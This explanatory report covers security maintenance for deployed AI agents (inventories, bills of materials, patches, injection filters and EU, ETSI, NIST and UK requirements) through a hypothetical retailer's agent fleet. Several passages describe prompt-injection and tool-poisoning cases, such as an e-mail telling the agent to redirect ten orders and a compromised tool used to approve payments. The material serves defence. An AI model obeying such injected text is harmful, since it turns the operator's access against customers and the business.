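# Security maintenance for deployed AI agents: malware definitions, updates, built-in protections and compliance checks

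## The parts of a deployed AI agent and who maintains them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text, but when connected to a mailbox, an order database or a command line, it can read messages, alter records and run programs, often with nobody watching each step. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies (two from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) lists the usual parts of an agent: the model, external tools, external data sources, a memory and planning workflows.

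Agents need maintenance for the same reasons as other software. Researchers find flaws in code that looked sound when it shipped, attackers invent methods that older protections do not detect, and people tamper with files. Maintenance starts with establishing what the agent consists of and who can change each part.

A hypothetical retailer runs 400 instances (running copies) of one agent that reads customers' e-mail and changes their orders. A supplier hosts the model on its own computers, and the software around the model is open source. The retailer has installed six skills, which are add-ons made of written instructions and often code. It has also installed two tool servers, one for e-mail and one for orders, which are programs that offer functions the agent can call. A trained classifier, the injection filter, flags hostile instructions in incoming text before they reach the model. All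 400 instances share a memory store of notes, such as a customer's preference for evening delivery.

### One request through the agent

The software around the model is called the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it broadly as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps state and has effects outside itself. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives an engineer's account of the harness inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The retailer's agent runs the same loop on orders instead of code. Suppose a customer writes to ask that order 7714 go to her office instead of her home.

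1. The harness assembles a prompt, the text that the model will process. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and, at the end, the customer's e-mail.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it returns a request to look up order 7714.
3. The harness runs the lookup through the order server, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.
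4. With the order record now in the prompt, the model requests a change of address. The harness runs that call too and appends the confirmation.
5. The model returns an ordinary message with no tool call in it, which ends the loop. The harness sends the message to the customer.

The model never accesses the order database directly. It produces text that names a tool and the values to pass to it, and the harness then calls the tool. Any check on what the agent may do should therefore be in the harness or the tool, where it works regardless of what the model produces.

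The prompt also comes from more than one source. In Codex, OpenAI's server controls the wording of the system message that opens the prompt, while the tool descriptions and instructions that follow come from the user's side. Codex resends the whole history with every query. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, so the harness replaces the history with a condensed version when it grows too long. Because all of this affects what the agent does next, a secure agent needs more than a good model. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, attackers can still exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, a tool with too many permissions or an exposed environment.

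### Who can change which part

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, distinguishes two roles that matter for maintenance. A developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. An operator ("system operator" in the standard) deploys the system in its own infrastructure or keeps it running there. One organisation can be both. The retailer is an operator, and it is also partly a developer because it wrote its own order server and four of its six skills.

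The supplier of a hosted **model** can retrain, replace or withdraw it, while the operator can only choose among the versions on offer. ETSI recommends that developers give early access to changes and offer versioned APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another). If an operator downloads a model's files and runs them itself, the model does not change until somebody replaces the files.

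The operator often writes only part of the **system prompt**, the standing instructions that precede every request. Codex, for example, ships with default instructions for each model and uses them unless the configuration points to another file. Upgrading the harness or switching models can therefore change the instructions even if nobody at the operator's company has edited them.

Maintainers and operators divide the work on the **harness** and its **libraries** (the packages of other people's code it depends on) in the traditional way. Maintainers publish fixes, which protect only the operators who install them. The retailer's engineers probably know the harness well but may never have heard of most of the libraries.

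Installing a **skill** means copying it into a directory that the harness reads, as *@skills* (2026) describes. Anyone who can write to that directory can change the agent's behaviour, and a plain copy does not pick up later corrections by the skill's author. Skills are also easy to miscount, because a list of plugins may omit them or nest them one level down. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a plugin can contain several skills along with tool servers and other parts, while the Codex application lists plugins and skills side by side.

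Many **tool servers** use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. When a harness connects, the server sends the names of its tools and plain-language descriptions of them, and *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) explains that these descriptions go into the model's context. Whoever runs the server therefore writes part of the prompt. Bolin adds that a server can change its list of tools during a session, and that the Codex sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, does not cover tools from MCP servers. *@skills* cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers in which 5.5% had tool-poisoning vulnerabilities, which allow hostile text in the tool descriptions.

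**Memory** differs from the parts above because the agent itself changes it as it works. If a customer's e-mail leads the agent to save a note, the customer has indirectly written to its memory. At the retailer, all 400 instances can then access that note.

The operator issues the **credentials**, the keys and tokens that let an agent into other systems. A credential is stale if it still works after it is no longer needed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among agents or protect them poorly.

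The last two protections are **malware definitions**, the data and rules a scanner uses to recognise malicious files, and the **injection filter**, which detects malicious text. Suppliers publish new versions of both, and the operator decides when to install them and how sensitive to make the filter. Both become less effective if nobody maintains them, because attackers change their files and phrasing.

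### Maintenance as a separate activity

Security hygiene is the common name for the recurring maintenance that keeps a system in the condition its operator has approved. Secure design comes earlier and settles what the agent may do, while incident response begins when something has gone wrong. If the retailer decides that its agent may change delivery addresses but may not issue refunds, that is a design decision. A monthly check that the agent's key still permits only address changes is hygiene, and cancelling the key after a theft is incident response. ETSI similarly treats maintenance as a separate phase, after deployment and before end of life, with duties to supply updates and monitor behaviour. The definition of hygiene used here is somewhat wider because it also includes the inventory and the review of access.

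The familiar forms of security maintenance predate AI agents by decades. An inventory lists what the organisation has. Patches correct flaws in software. Antivirus programs compare files with regularly updated malware definitions. Access control restricts who can reach which system, and periodic review removes permissions that people have accumulated. All four still apply to agents, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing security frameworks instead of building a separate discipline. However, three properties of agents make these measures insufficient.

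A language model receives its instructions and the data it processes as one stream of text, whereas a conventional program keeps them apart. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. The agencies give the example of a phishing e-mail that induces an e-mail-monitoring agent to download malware. At the retailer, a message about a late parcel might end with a line telling the assistant to redirect the last ten orders to a new address. Harnesses label the items in a prompt by role, and Bolin gives the order of priority in Codex as system, developer, user, assistant. He says the role indicates how much weight the content should have, so the labels make an agent less likely to obey the wrong text but do not rule it out.

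Plain text therefore matters for security maintenance. A web page, a saved note or a tool's reply can carry an attack even if it contains no code. The agencies point out that tools can send arbitrary instructions back to the model, and that agents more often select tools with persuasive descriptions. An antivirus scanner built to recognise malicious programs would not flag such a description.

Agents are also probabilistic. The same prompt can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model and differences in context or surroundings, so a single successful test proves little. Suppose the retailer's agent mishandles one address change in 200. If the errors are independent, a test with 20 such e-mails will show no error about nine times in ten (0.995^20 ≈ 0.90). At 20,000 address changes a day, the same rate produces about 100 mistakes. The maintainer of an agent must therefore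 often check whether an error rate has changed, rather than whether a bug is gone, as with a patch to an accounting program.

The remaining difference is that the operator does not control every part of a hosted agent. Even if the retailer froze every file on its machines, the supplier could still change the agent by changing the model or the system message. Suppliers can also change other hosted software. But a change to a hosted payroll service usually shows up in a feature or a screen, whereas a change to a model may alter how the agent responds to a kind of e-mail that nobody has thought to test.

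### Making the inventory

A bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a system's components, with their versions and suppliers. The current reference for ordinary software is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in more than a dozen countries. It specifies eight facts to record about each component: name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, a hash and the algorithm that produced the hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Tools generate these lists automatically in two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. Each new version of the software should come with a new list, and any missing fact should be marked as unknown or withheld.

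When someone announces a flaw in a library, an operator with a complete list of its agents' parts can search the list and know within minutes whether the flaw affects them, instead of having to ask around.

For agents, however, CISA's minimum can miss important components. It lets a list leave out files that are not code, though the list may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. An agent's system prompt, the written part of a skill and the descriptions from a tool server are all plain text that steers its behaviour, and a list could omit all of them and still satisfy the guidance. CISA notes that AI software may need further entries and refers readers to voluntary guidance from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which adds several. These are grouped in seven clusters: the list itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties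 and performance indicators. Two entries are especially useful for agents. One describes how data flows between components and out to external services, and the other records security controls, such as protections against prompt injection. The group considered an entry for the system's degree of autonomy but left it out, partly because jurisdictions may treat the matter differently. An operator can easily add that entry to its own list.

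Hosted models are still difficult to document. The G7 guidance calls for a hash of the model, or the word "unknown" if the author of the list has no access to the files. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the operator never has access to the files of a closed model. The survey makes a conceptual proposal for an "Agent Bill of Materials", which adds model weights, system prompts, the initial state of memory and tool servers to the ordinary list. For closed models, the supplier would issue a certificate that ties the model's name to a particular version of the service. Without such a certificate, the entry for a hosted model relies on what the supplier says.

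*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes recording each add-on skill's name, version, hash, declared permissions, dependencies, origin and known flaws. For tool servers, *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs to see the installed package and also the tools' names, descriptions and parameters, which directly affect which tools the agent calls and how. The reviewer can save the descriptions with a hash of them and review them again whenever the hash changes.

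Each line then needs an owner, one person or team inside the operator's organisation who must act when the part changes or expires. For parts that outsiders control, the owner mostly watches for notices and decides what to do about them. The retailer's inventory might look like this.

| Part | What the register records | Who can change it | Owner at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (hosted) | Supplier, version identifier; hash "unknown" | Supplier; the retailer selects the version | AI platform team |
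| System prompt | Full text, version, hash | Retailer; the harness and the model supplier may add text | Customer service manager |
| Harness (open source) | Release number, hash | Project maintainers publish; the retailer installs | AI platform team |
| Libraries | Generated list with versions and hashes | Their maintainers publish; the retailer installs | AI platform team |
| Four in-house skills: address changes, cancellations, returns, delivery status | Version, hash, permissions, dependencies | Retailer; anyone with write access to the skills directory | Customer service developers |
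| Two public skills: PDF reading, translation | The same, plus source and date of copying | Outside authors; anyone with write access to the skills directory | Customer service developers |
| E-mail tool server | Vendor, version, hash of the tool descriptions | Vendor | Messaging team |
| Order tool server | Build number, hash of the tool descriptions | Retailer | Order systems team |
| Injection filter | Version, sensitivity setting, date of last update | Supplier publishes; the retailer installs and sets sensitivity | Security team |
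| Malware scanner and definitions | Program version, date of definitions | Supplier publishes; the retailer installs | Security team |
| Memory store (shared) | Location, who may write to it, date and hash of last snapshot | The agent, during work; administrators | AI platform team |
| Credentials | One key identifier per instance, permissions, expiry date; never the key itself | Retailer | Identity team |
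| Instances | 400 entries, each with its key identifier and software versions | Retailer | AI platform team |

ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known-good state, which for an agent means a saved combination of model, software, settings and memory that passed its tests. To do this, operators need to know which versions belonged together, and the hashes and dates also record that. The hosted model is again the weak point, because the retailer can return to an earlier version only while the supplier still offers it.

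The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that a bill of materials improves security only when it feeds other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. ANSSI, the French cyber agency, likewise says in its note on the same guidance, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), that the benefit depends on combining the list with the right tools.

### Comparing the register with what is running

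A register records what the organisation believes it has, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, periodically comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key not listed in it. They do not specify how often to make the comparison. Because software can start and stop instances within minutes, an automated comparison every night seems a reasonable minimum for a fleet like the retailer's.

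The comparison should use more than one record. The hosting platform can list the instances it runs, but not a copy that an employee started on a laptop. That copy still has to call the model and the order server, so it leaves traces in the supplier's usage records and the order server's log of keys.

Suppose the retailer counts 409 running agents, of which 396 match the register and 13 do not, while four registered instances are not running. The 13 may be test copies that a team forgot to shut down. Nobody patches them or updates their filters, and any compliance figure based on the register leaves them out, so it looks better than it should. The four missing instances are a smaller problem. Their keys may still work, so the identity team should cancel the keys or confirm that the instances are coming back.

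For the 396 that match, a script then computes the hashes of the harness, prompt and skills on each machine and compares them with the register. It also checks the dates of the malware definitions and the filter against the register. The agencies recommend keeping an approved list of tools and versions, and checking regularly that they are still secure. Someone has to investigate any mismatch, though the cause may be innocent, such as an update that reached 390 machines and failed on six.

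If the order server refuses unregistered keys, an unregistered copy of the agent cannot change an order, which makes the register much harder to ignore. The rule fails if the copy uses a registered instance's key. Partly for this reason, the retailer gives each instance its own key, so the log shows when the same key is in use on two machines at once.

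## What standards and laws require as a minimum

Most of what governments and standards bodies have published about the security of AI agents is advice that operators can ignore without penalty. European standards are stricter in form, because anyone claiming to follow one must meet the requirements it marks with "shall", while "should" marks a recommendation. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract demands it, and only legislation binds everyone within its scope.

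The most detailed legislation on software maintenance, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, binds the companies that put software on the market, not the organisations that run it. The retailer with 400 agents could leave a published fix uninstalled for a year without breaching that Act. It might well be breaching data protection law, because the agent handles customers' names and addresses. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security appropriate to the risk and regular testing of that security, but it sets no patch deadline and does not mention agents or filters. Operators also have to consult the advice and the standards to find out what counts as enough.

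### Advice from six national agencies

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies published the joint guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* in May 2026. It consists entirely of recommendations. The design recommendations are mainly for developers, the development ones for developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation ones for vendors and operators.

Before recommending any technical measures, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should also consider whether a simpler solution would do, or whether they could drop the task. The agencies suggest classifying each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily it can be reversed. Even changing a delivery address can be risky, because a thief could use it to collect other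 people's parcels. The retailer might let the agent change an address freely while the parcel is in the warehouse, but require a person's approval once the van has left.

The agencies advise developers to build in versioning and rollback, and to check that outside components are up to date and come from trusted sources before including them. Operators should regularly audit identities and privileges for drift, run regular security assessments such as penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), and clearly assign responsibility for errors. Agents should also prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code.

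The guidance contains almost no numbers. It sets no deadline for patches and no interval for updating filters, and "regularly" could mean weekly or yearly. The agencies attribute this to immature standards and to gaps in current evaluation methods that make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Until that improves, they advise organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency. The document works best as a list of questions for suppliers, a use the agencies themselves suggest.

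### The European standard's maintenance clause

The ETSI standard EN 304 223, published in December 2025, covers AI models and systems in general, except systems built only for academic research. It began as a technical specification in April 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

Its clause on updates, patches and mitigations is short enough to go through in full.

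- **Ordinary updates.** Developers *shall* provide security updates and patches "where possible" and notify operators of them. Operators *shall* deliver them to end-users.
- **Cases without a fix.** Developers *shall* have mechanisms and contingency plans to reduce the risk, particularly where they cannot provide an update.
- **Major updates.** Developers *should* treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security testing.
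- **Help for operators.** Developers *should* help operators to evaluate and respond to changes in the model.

The clause sets no deadlines. A developer could take six months to release a patch, and an operator another six to install it, and they would still meet the requirements to provide and deliver it.

The standard also only recommends retesting for major updates. Two requirements elsewhere in the standard partly make up for this. Developers must assess the security of everything they release, and both developers and operators must re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. These requirements might not cover a supplier that changes a hosted model without calling the change a release. Operators must also tell end-users before updating a model, so a retailer that claims to follow the standard has to know about the update in advance.

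"Where possible" matters more for agents than for most software. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), an American think tank, told the US government that prompt injection may be impossible to remove completely. ETSI requires developers to tell operators which threats they cannot resolve, and operators to tell end-users, preferably with a description of the risk and recommended actions. Operators must then apply controls, but they may weigh the cost of those controls against their own tolerance for risk.

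In the retailer's case, the model supplier could meet its part of this duty by warning that hostile e-mails may still steer the agent. The retailer would have to pass the warning on to its users and decide which controls are worth paying for. Customers can do very little with a warning that someone else's e-mail might redirect their parcels, so their protection depends almost entirely on which controls the retailer chooses.

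Operators must also log system and user actions, and create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans. If they use a poorly documented component, they must justify the choice in writing and carry out a risk assessment. Developers must publish hashes of the model components they share. Keeping a log of changes to system prompts is recommended but not required.

### American guidance still in preparation

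The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must draw on and many companies use voluntarily. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that people writing an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, an overlay for agents could replace "within an organisation-defined time" with a number of days.

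NIST has not published a control overlay for AI agents. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project lists five proposed use cases, including single agents and groups of agents. So far NIST has published only an August 2025 concept paper and a January 2026 annotated outline for predictive AI, such as systems that score credit applications. The most recent change, dated 20 October 2026, was to the project's name, which had been Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. An executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

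NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also asked for comments in January 2026 through its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published in May as NIST AI 800-5, reported wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worry about them is slowing adoption. Most commenters thought that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

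AI 800-5 records what commenters believe and imposes no duties. Many of them sell agents or security products, so their agreement that the field needs guidance does not show which measures work. Wallsten's *Securing AI Agent Systems* lists the most frequent requests in the filings, including an overlay or profile specific to agents, narrowly scoped credentials, monitoring with rollback, and a layer of fixed rules that enforces policy whatever the model produces. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that federal incident rules do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. For example, the retailer's agent could use a valid key and a permitted tool to send ten parcels to a thief without anyone breaking into anything in the usual sense.

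### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even for free. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

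The Act's duties start in stages. Rules on the bodies that will assess products began to apply on 11 June 2026, and reporting duties on 11 September 2026. The rest, including the duty to provide security updates, applies from 11 December 2027. Between the last two dates, a manufacturer has to report an attack on its software but has no duty under the Act to fix the flaw that was exploited.

From December 2027, the EU Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities effectively throughout each product's support period. Article 13 sets a minimum period of five years, unless the product is likely to be used for less time. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay and generally provide security updates free of charge, separately from feature updates where technically feasible. Once issued, each security update must remain available for at least ten years or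 for the rest of the support period, whichever is longer.

Once a manufacturer has released a substantially modified version of its software, an exception allows it to fix only the newest version, provided that users can move to it free of charge and without extra costs for adapting their systems. This is usually harmless for an accounting program. It will matter for agents because their harnesses change quickly, and an operator that upgrades its harness to get a fix may also get new default instructions.

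The reporting duty has two triggers. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, for which there must be reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The other is a severe incident affecting the product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* web page on reporting gives the deadlines:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
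|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective measure is available | Within a month |

If a company learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the agent harness it sells, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If a patch is ready the following Monday, the final report is due two weeks later. The company files each report once, through a single platform, which passes it to a national computer security incident response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Article 14 also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users. Operators should therefore make sure that someone reads their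 suppliers' notices the day they arrive.

On 27 July 2026, the Commission published guidance on the Act. It is not binding, as Noerr's *EU Commission sets out details of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes, but it gives the Commission's official reading. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the guidance, reporting duties continue after the support period ends, but a manufacturer need not report exploitation it already knew about before 11 September 2026. If the flaw is in somebody else's component, the manufacturer must report it only when an attacker has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product, though it must still deal with the flaw and normally tell the component's maintainer.

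These reporting rules are hard to apply to prompt injection. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include an agent's tendency to obey hostile text. On that reading, one documented attack on a customer's agent would start the 24-hour reporting period. But the final report is due only after a corrective measure is available, and the regulation does not settle whether a better filter counts as one if the manufacturer can reduce the susceptibility but never remove it.

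### When an agent falls within the Act

Whether an agent is in scope depends first on where its software runs. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance treats software as a product if users obtain it and run it on their own side, but not if it runs elsewhere and they only access it. An agent installed on a laptop is therefore in scope, while one that people use only through a web browser is generally not.

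A remote service can still be in scope as part of an installed product, but only if it processes data at a distance, the product cannot perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed and developed it or had someone else do so under its responsibility. The European Union cites the example of a mobile app that needs a database service developed by the app's manufacturer.

Under this test, whether the Act covers an agent's model can depend on who supplies it. If a company sells an installed coding agent that depends on its own hosted model, the model appears to meet all three conditions, and the Act would cover both the agent and the model. If the harness calls a model from an unrelated supplier, the model fails the last condition and only the harness is in scope, though the harness manufacturer would still have to consider the model in its risk assessment. For cloud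 services outside the Act's scope, the recitals refer to Directive 2022/2555 (NIS2), which applies to cloud providers of medium size or larger. Hosted models offered as a service would probably come under that directive.

Open-source software is in scope only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A volunteer project that gives its harness away is out of scope, though a foundation that supports such a project may have lighter duties as an "open-source software steward". Supplying free software can still count as commercial if the software is a platform through which the manufacturer earns money from other services, so a free harness may well be in scope if its publisher sells access to the model behind it.

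The retailer wrote its order server for its own use and does not supply it to anyone else, so the Act does not apply to that server. If the retailer packaged the whole agent and sold it under its own name for other shops to install, it would become the manufacturer of the entire product, even though it had bought or copied most of the parts.

An update that substantially modifies a product also makes it a new product under the Act. Substantial modifications include changes that alter the product's intended purpose or affect its compliance with the security requirements. Most software updates are not substantial modifications. Under the guidance, however, even a security update can be one if it introduces risks that the original risk assessment did not cover, for example by materially altering data flows or adding interfaces that outsiders can reach. A developer that connects an existing agent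 to a new tool server should therefore check whether its risk assessment covered such a connection.

### Cybersecurity in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies more narrowly, to high-risk AI systems. These must withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance, including through data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead a model. Most of the Act's obligations fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed. Organisations that deploy high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the systems operate. ETSI warns that an operator that changes a system can become a provider itself.

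An agent that changes delivery addresses is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act, whereas one that ranks job applicants would be. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk system covered by both laws counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets those of the Cyber Resilience Act and its declaration of conformity demonstrates this.

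### Cyber Essentials as a comparison

None of these instruments sets a deadline in days for the retailer to install a patch, but the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme does. The government-backed scheme certifies basic security in organisations of any kind, based on five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access and malware protection. It is voluntary, although some public contracts require it. Version 3.3 of its technical requirements has applied since 27 April 2026.

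The scheme gives organisations 14 days from release to install a fix for a serious vulnerability. A vulnerability is serious if the vendor calls it critical or high-risk, if it scores at least 7 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or if the vendor does not disclose its severity. Organisations must also remove software that is no longer supported, or isolate it from the internet. Under the current questionnaire, an organisation that misses the 14-day deadline automatically fails the assessment.

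This rule fits the conventional parts of an agent well, because the scheme's definition of software includes libraries, scripts and extensions, and a fix can be a configuration change as well as a patch. The retailer could apply the deadline to its harness and tool servers now. The supplier patches the hosted model, and the retailer can only check that the supplier has promised to do so. The rule does not apply to an improved injection filter if the supplier releases it without linking it to a vulnerability, because the filter then has no severity score and does not count as a fix under the scheme.

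An organisation can meet the malware control in either of two ways. It can run anti-malware software, keep it updated as the vendor recommends, and have it block malicious code and connections to malicious websites. Or it can allow only approved applications to run, identified by code signing (a cryptographic mark of who published them). Either method helps against a skill that contains a malicious program, but neither is designed to check a skill's written instructions, which are not an application. If the approved applications include the Python interpreter, a malicious script may run inside it without being a separate application.

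### One floor for everyone or duties graded by risk

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), which represents technology companies, argued in its comments to NIST that overly prescriptive or blanket rules could hold back useful agents without meaningfully improving privacy or security. The argument has some force, because an agent that drafts meeting notes does not need the same controls as one that pays invoices, and money spent on the first is not available for the second. Wallsten likewise found that requests for human oversight graded by risk were among the most common in the filings.

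Grading systems by risk is difficult because a weakness in one connected system can expose the others. According to a recital of the Cyber Resilience Act, even less critical products can give an attacker a first foothold from which to reach others. The six agencies give a fictional example in which an attacker compromises a low-risk tool in a procurement agent's workflow, inherits the agent's excessive privileges and approves payments.

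ETSI lets operators weigh the cost of controls against their own tolerance for risk, so an operator can save money by accepting more risk. The Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act is stricter with manufacturers. They must assess risk based on the product's intended purpose and foreseeable use, and the result may differ from what their own risk appetite would suggest.

The Act combines the two approaches. Its essential requirements apply to every product in scope, but the level of security they require depends on the risks. Certain important products, including some whose core function is security, face stricter assessment. Rules for agents could follow the same pattern. Keeping an inventory, removing unsupported software and installing urgent patches cost roughly the same whatever the agent does, so there is little reason to exempt anyone. Human approval and extensive testing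 are expensive, so it makes sense to vary them with the harm an agent could cause.

### Developers or operators

The argument for placing the burden on developers is that the retailer cannot inspect or repair its hosted model, and that a flaw a harness maintainer could fix once would otherwise need separate workarounds at thousands of companies. The Cyber Resilience Act reflects this reasoning.

A developer, however, does not know where its agent will be used. In *CCC and CRA Response to Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) told NIST that an agent's risk depends heavily on who is using it, for what and in which context. They were writing for the Computing Research Association and its Computing Community Consortium, which represent academic and industrial researchers. Operators choose what an agent can access, and a harness that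 is harmless with read-only access to a product catalogue becomes dangerous with a key to the payment system. Operators also decide whether to install fixes. Article 6 of the Cyber Resilience Act allows for this by requiring products to meet its requirements provided that they have been properly maintained and the necessary updates installed, but the Act does not require operators to do either.

Greenstadt and colleagues add that accountability for failures may be hard to assign, especially when AI has written the agent's code. That is a good reason to assign duties before a failure. The most workable rule is that each party must maintain the parts it can change and tell the others what it cannot fix. ETSI comes close to this, but its duty to warn operators about unresolved threats does not oblige anyone to make the agent safe to use despite them. For prompt injection, that work falls mainly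 to operators because they control the agent's permissions. Developers can make it much easier by shipping the agent with few permissions switched on.

### Checklists and actual security

Complying with a long list of controls can take effort away from security. The retailer could train its staff, write its policies and document every component, and still run an agent that follows instructions in a hostile e-mail. Greenstadt and colleagues describe a university system that is considering "AI Risk Officers", who would have to approve AI research in advance. They ask who would have the expertise for the job, and what would happen to work that an officer refused.

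Agents make the problem worse because a completed compliance item proves less than it does for ordinary software. *Agent Security RFI*, a filing by the Center for a New American Security, describes conventional software flaws as ones engineers can find line by line and patch precisely. By comparison, nobody can fully specify or exhaustively test an agent, and its vulnerabilities remain very hard to eliminate. An installed patch is therefore good evidence that a flaw in a software library is gone, but an updated filter doesn't show that an agent's vulnerability has been fixed.

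Vague requirements are more open to this abuse than precise ones. A company can answer "maintain human oversight" with a policy document, while "install critical fixes within 14 days" can be checked against installation records. Greenstadt and colleagues ask NIST to turn "human-in-the-loop" into specific, testable practices for agents that write code, with named roles, approval steps for AI-generated changes and criteria for adequate oversight. They object more to bad checklists than to checklists as such. A short list of measures that someone can verify on the running system would avoid most of the harm, though separate tests of how well the agent resists attack would still be needed.

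### Secure design before patching

More broadly, the researchers complain that security work starts too late. They quote an earlier consortium paper that describes defenders as "routinely playing catch-up" because people secure systems only after designing or even deploying them. They want NIST to create incentives for industry to design AI systems securely from the start. They also doubt that existing guardrails, which mainly prevent accidents and misuse by non-experts, will stop malicious attackers who use their own agents.

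For prompt injection they are largely right. A patch removes a known flaw, but prompt injection works because of the way language models process text, and attackers can reword an injection to get past each new filter. A design decision can remove a whole class of harm. If the retailer's order server allows address changes only on the order under discussion, an e-mail cannot get ten parcels redirected, however persuasive it is.

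Even good design will not remove the need for patching. The order server that enforces the rule is itself software, and researchers will keep finding flaws in its libraries. Most agents that need protection today are already running, and their operators cannot wait for the next generation. The Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements therefore have two parts, one covering the properties of the product and the other covering the handling of vulnerabilities afterwards.

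A harness can record every tool call that passes through it, and both ETSI and the six agencies ask operators to keep logs. Greenstadt and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a way to audit an agent's actions does not currently exist. But nobody can yet reliably work out from such records why the model made a particular choice. A law can already require a record of what an agent did, but a requirement to fully explain why it did so would be hard to meet.

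The table lists the duties most relevant to maintenance. The evidence it mentions is what each law or standard calls for, which is often less than a careful customer would want to see.

| Instrument | Duty | Duty-holder | Legal force | Evidence demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance of six agencies (May 2026) | Use agents for low-risk tasks; keep components current; limit privileges; provide rollback | Developers, vendors and operators | Advice | None to an outside body; recommends logs, audits and attestation |
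| ETSI EN 304 223: updates | Provide updates where possible and deliver them to users | Developers provide; operators deliver | "Shall" in a voluntary standard | Maintenance plans and an audit trail from developers; logs from operators |
| ETSI EN 304 223: threats without a fix | Plan for them and warn those affected | Developers plan and warn operators; operators warn end-users | "Shall" in a voluntary standard | The warnings themselves |
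| ETSI EN 304 223: major updates | Repeat security testing | Developers | "Should" in a voluntary standard | Test findings, which developers should share with operators |
| NIST overlays for agents | None yet | None yet | Not published | None yet |
| Cyber Resilience Act: updates | Handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates during the support period | Manufacturers | Binding from 11 December 2027 | Risk assessment, technical documentation including a bill of materials, declaration of conformity |
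| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Report within 24 and 72 hours, then submit a final report | Manufacturers | Binding since 11 September 2026 | The reports, through the single platform |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Make high-risk systems resilient to attack | Providers | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Technical documentation and conformity assessment |
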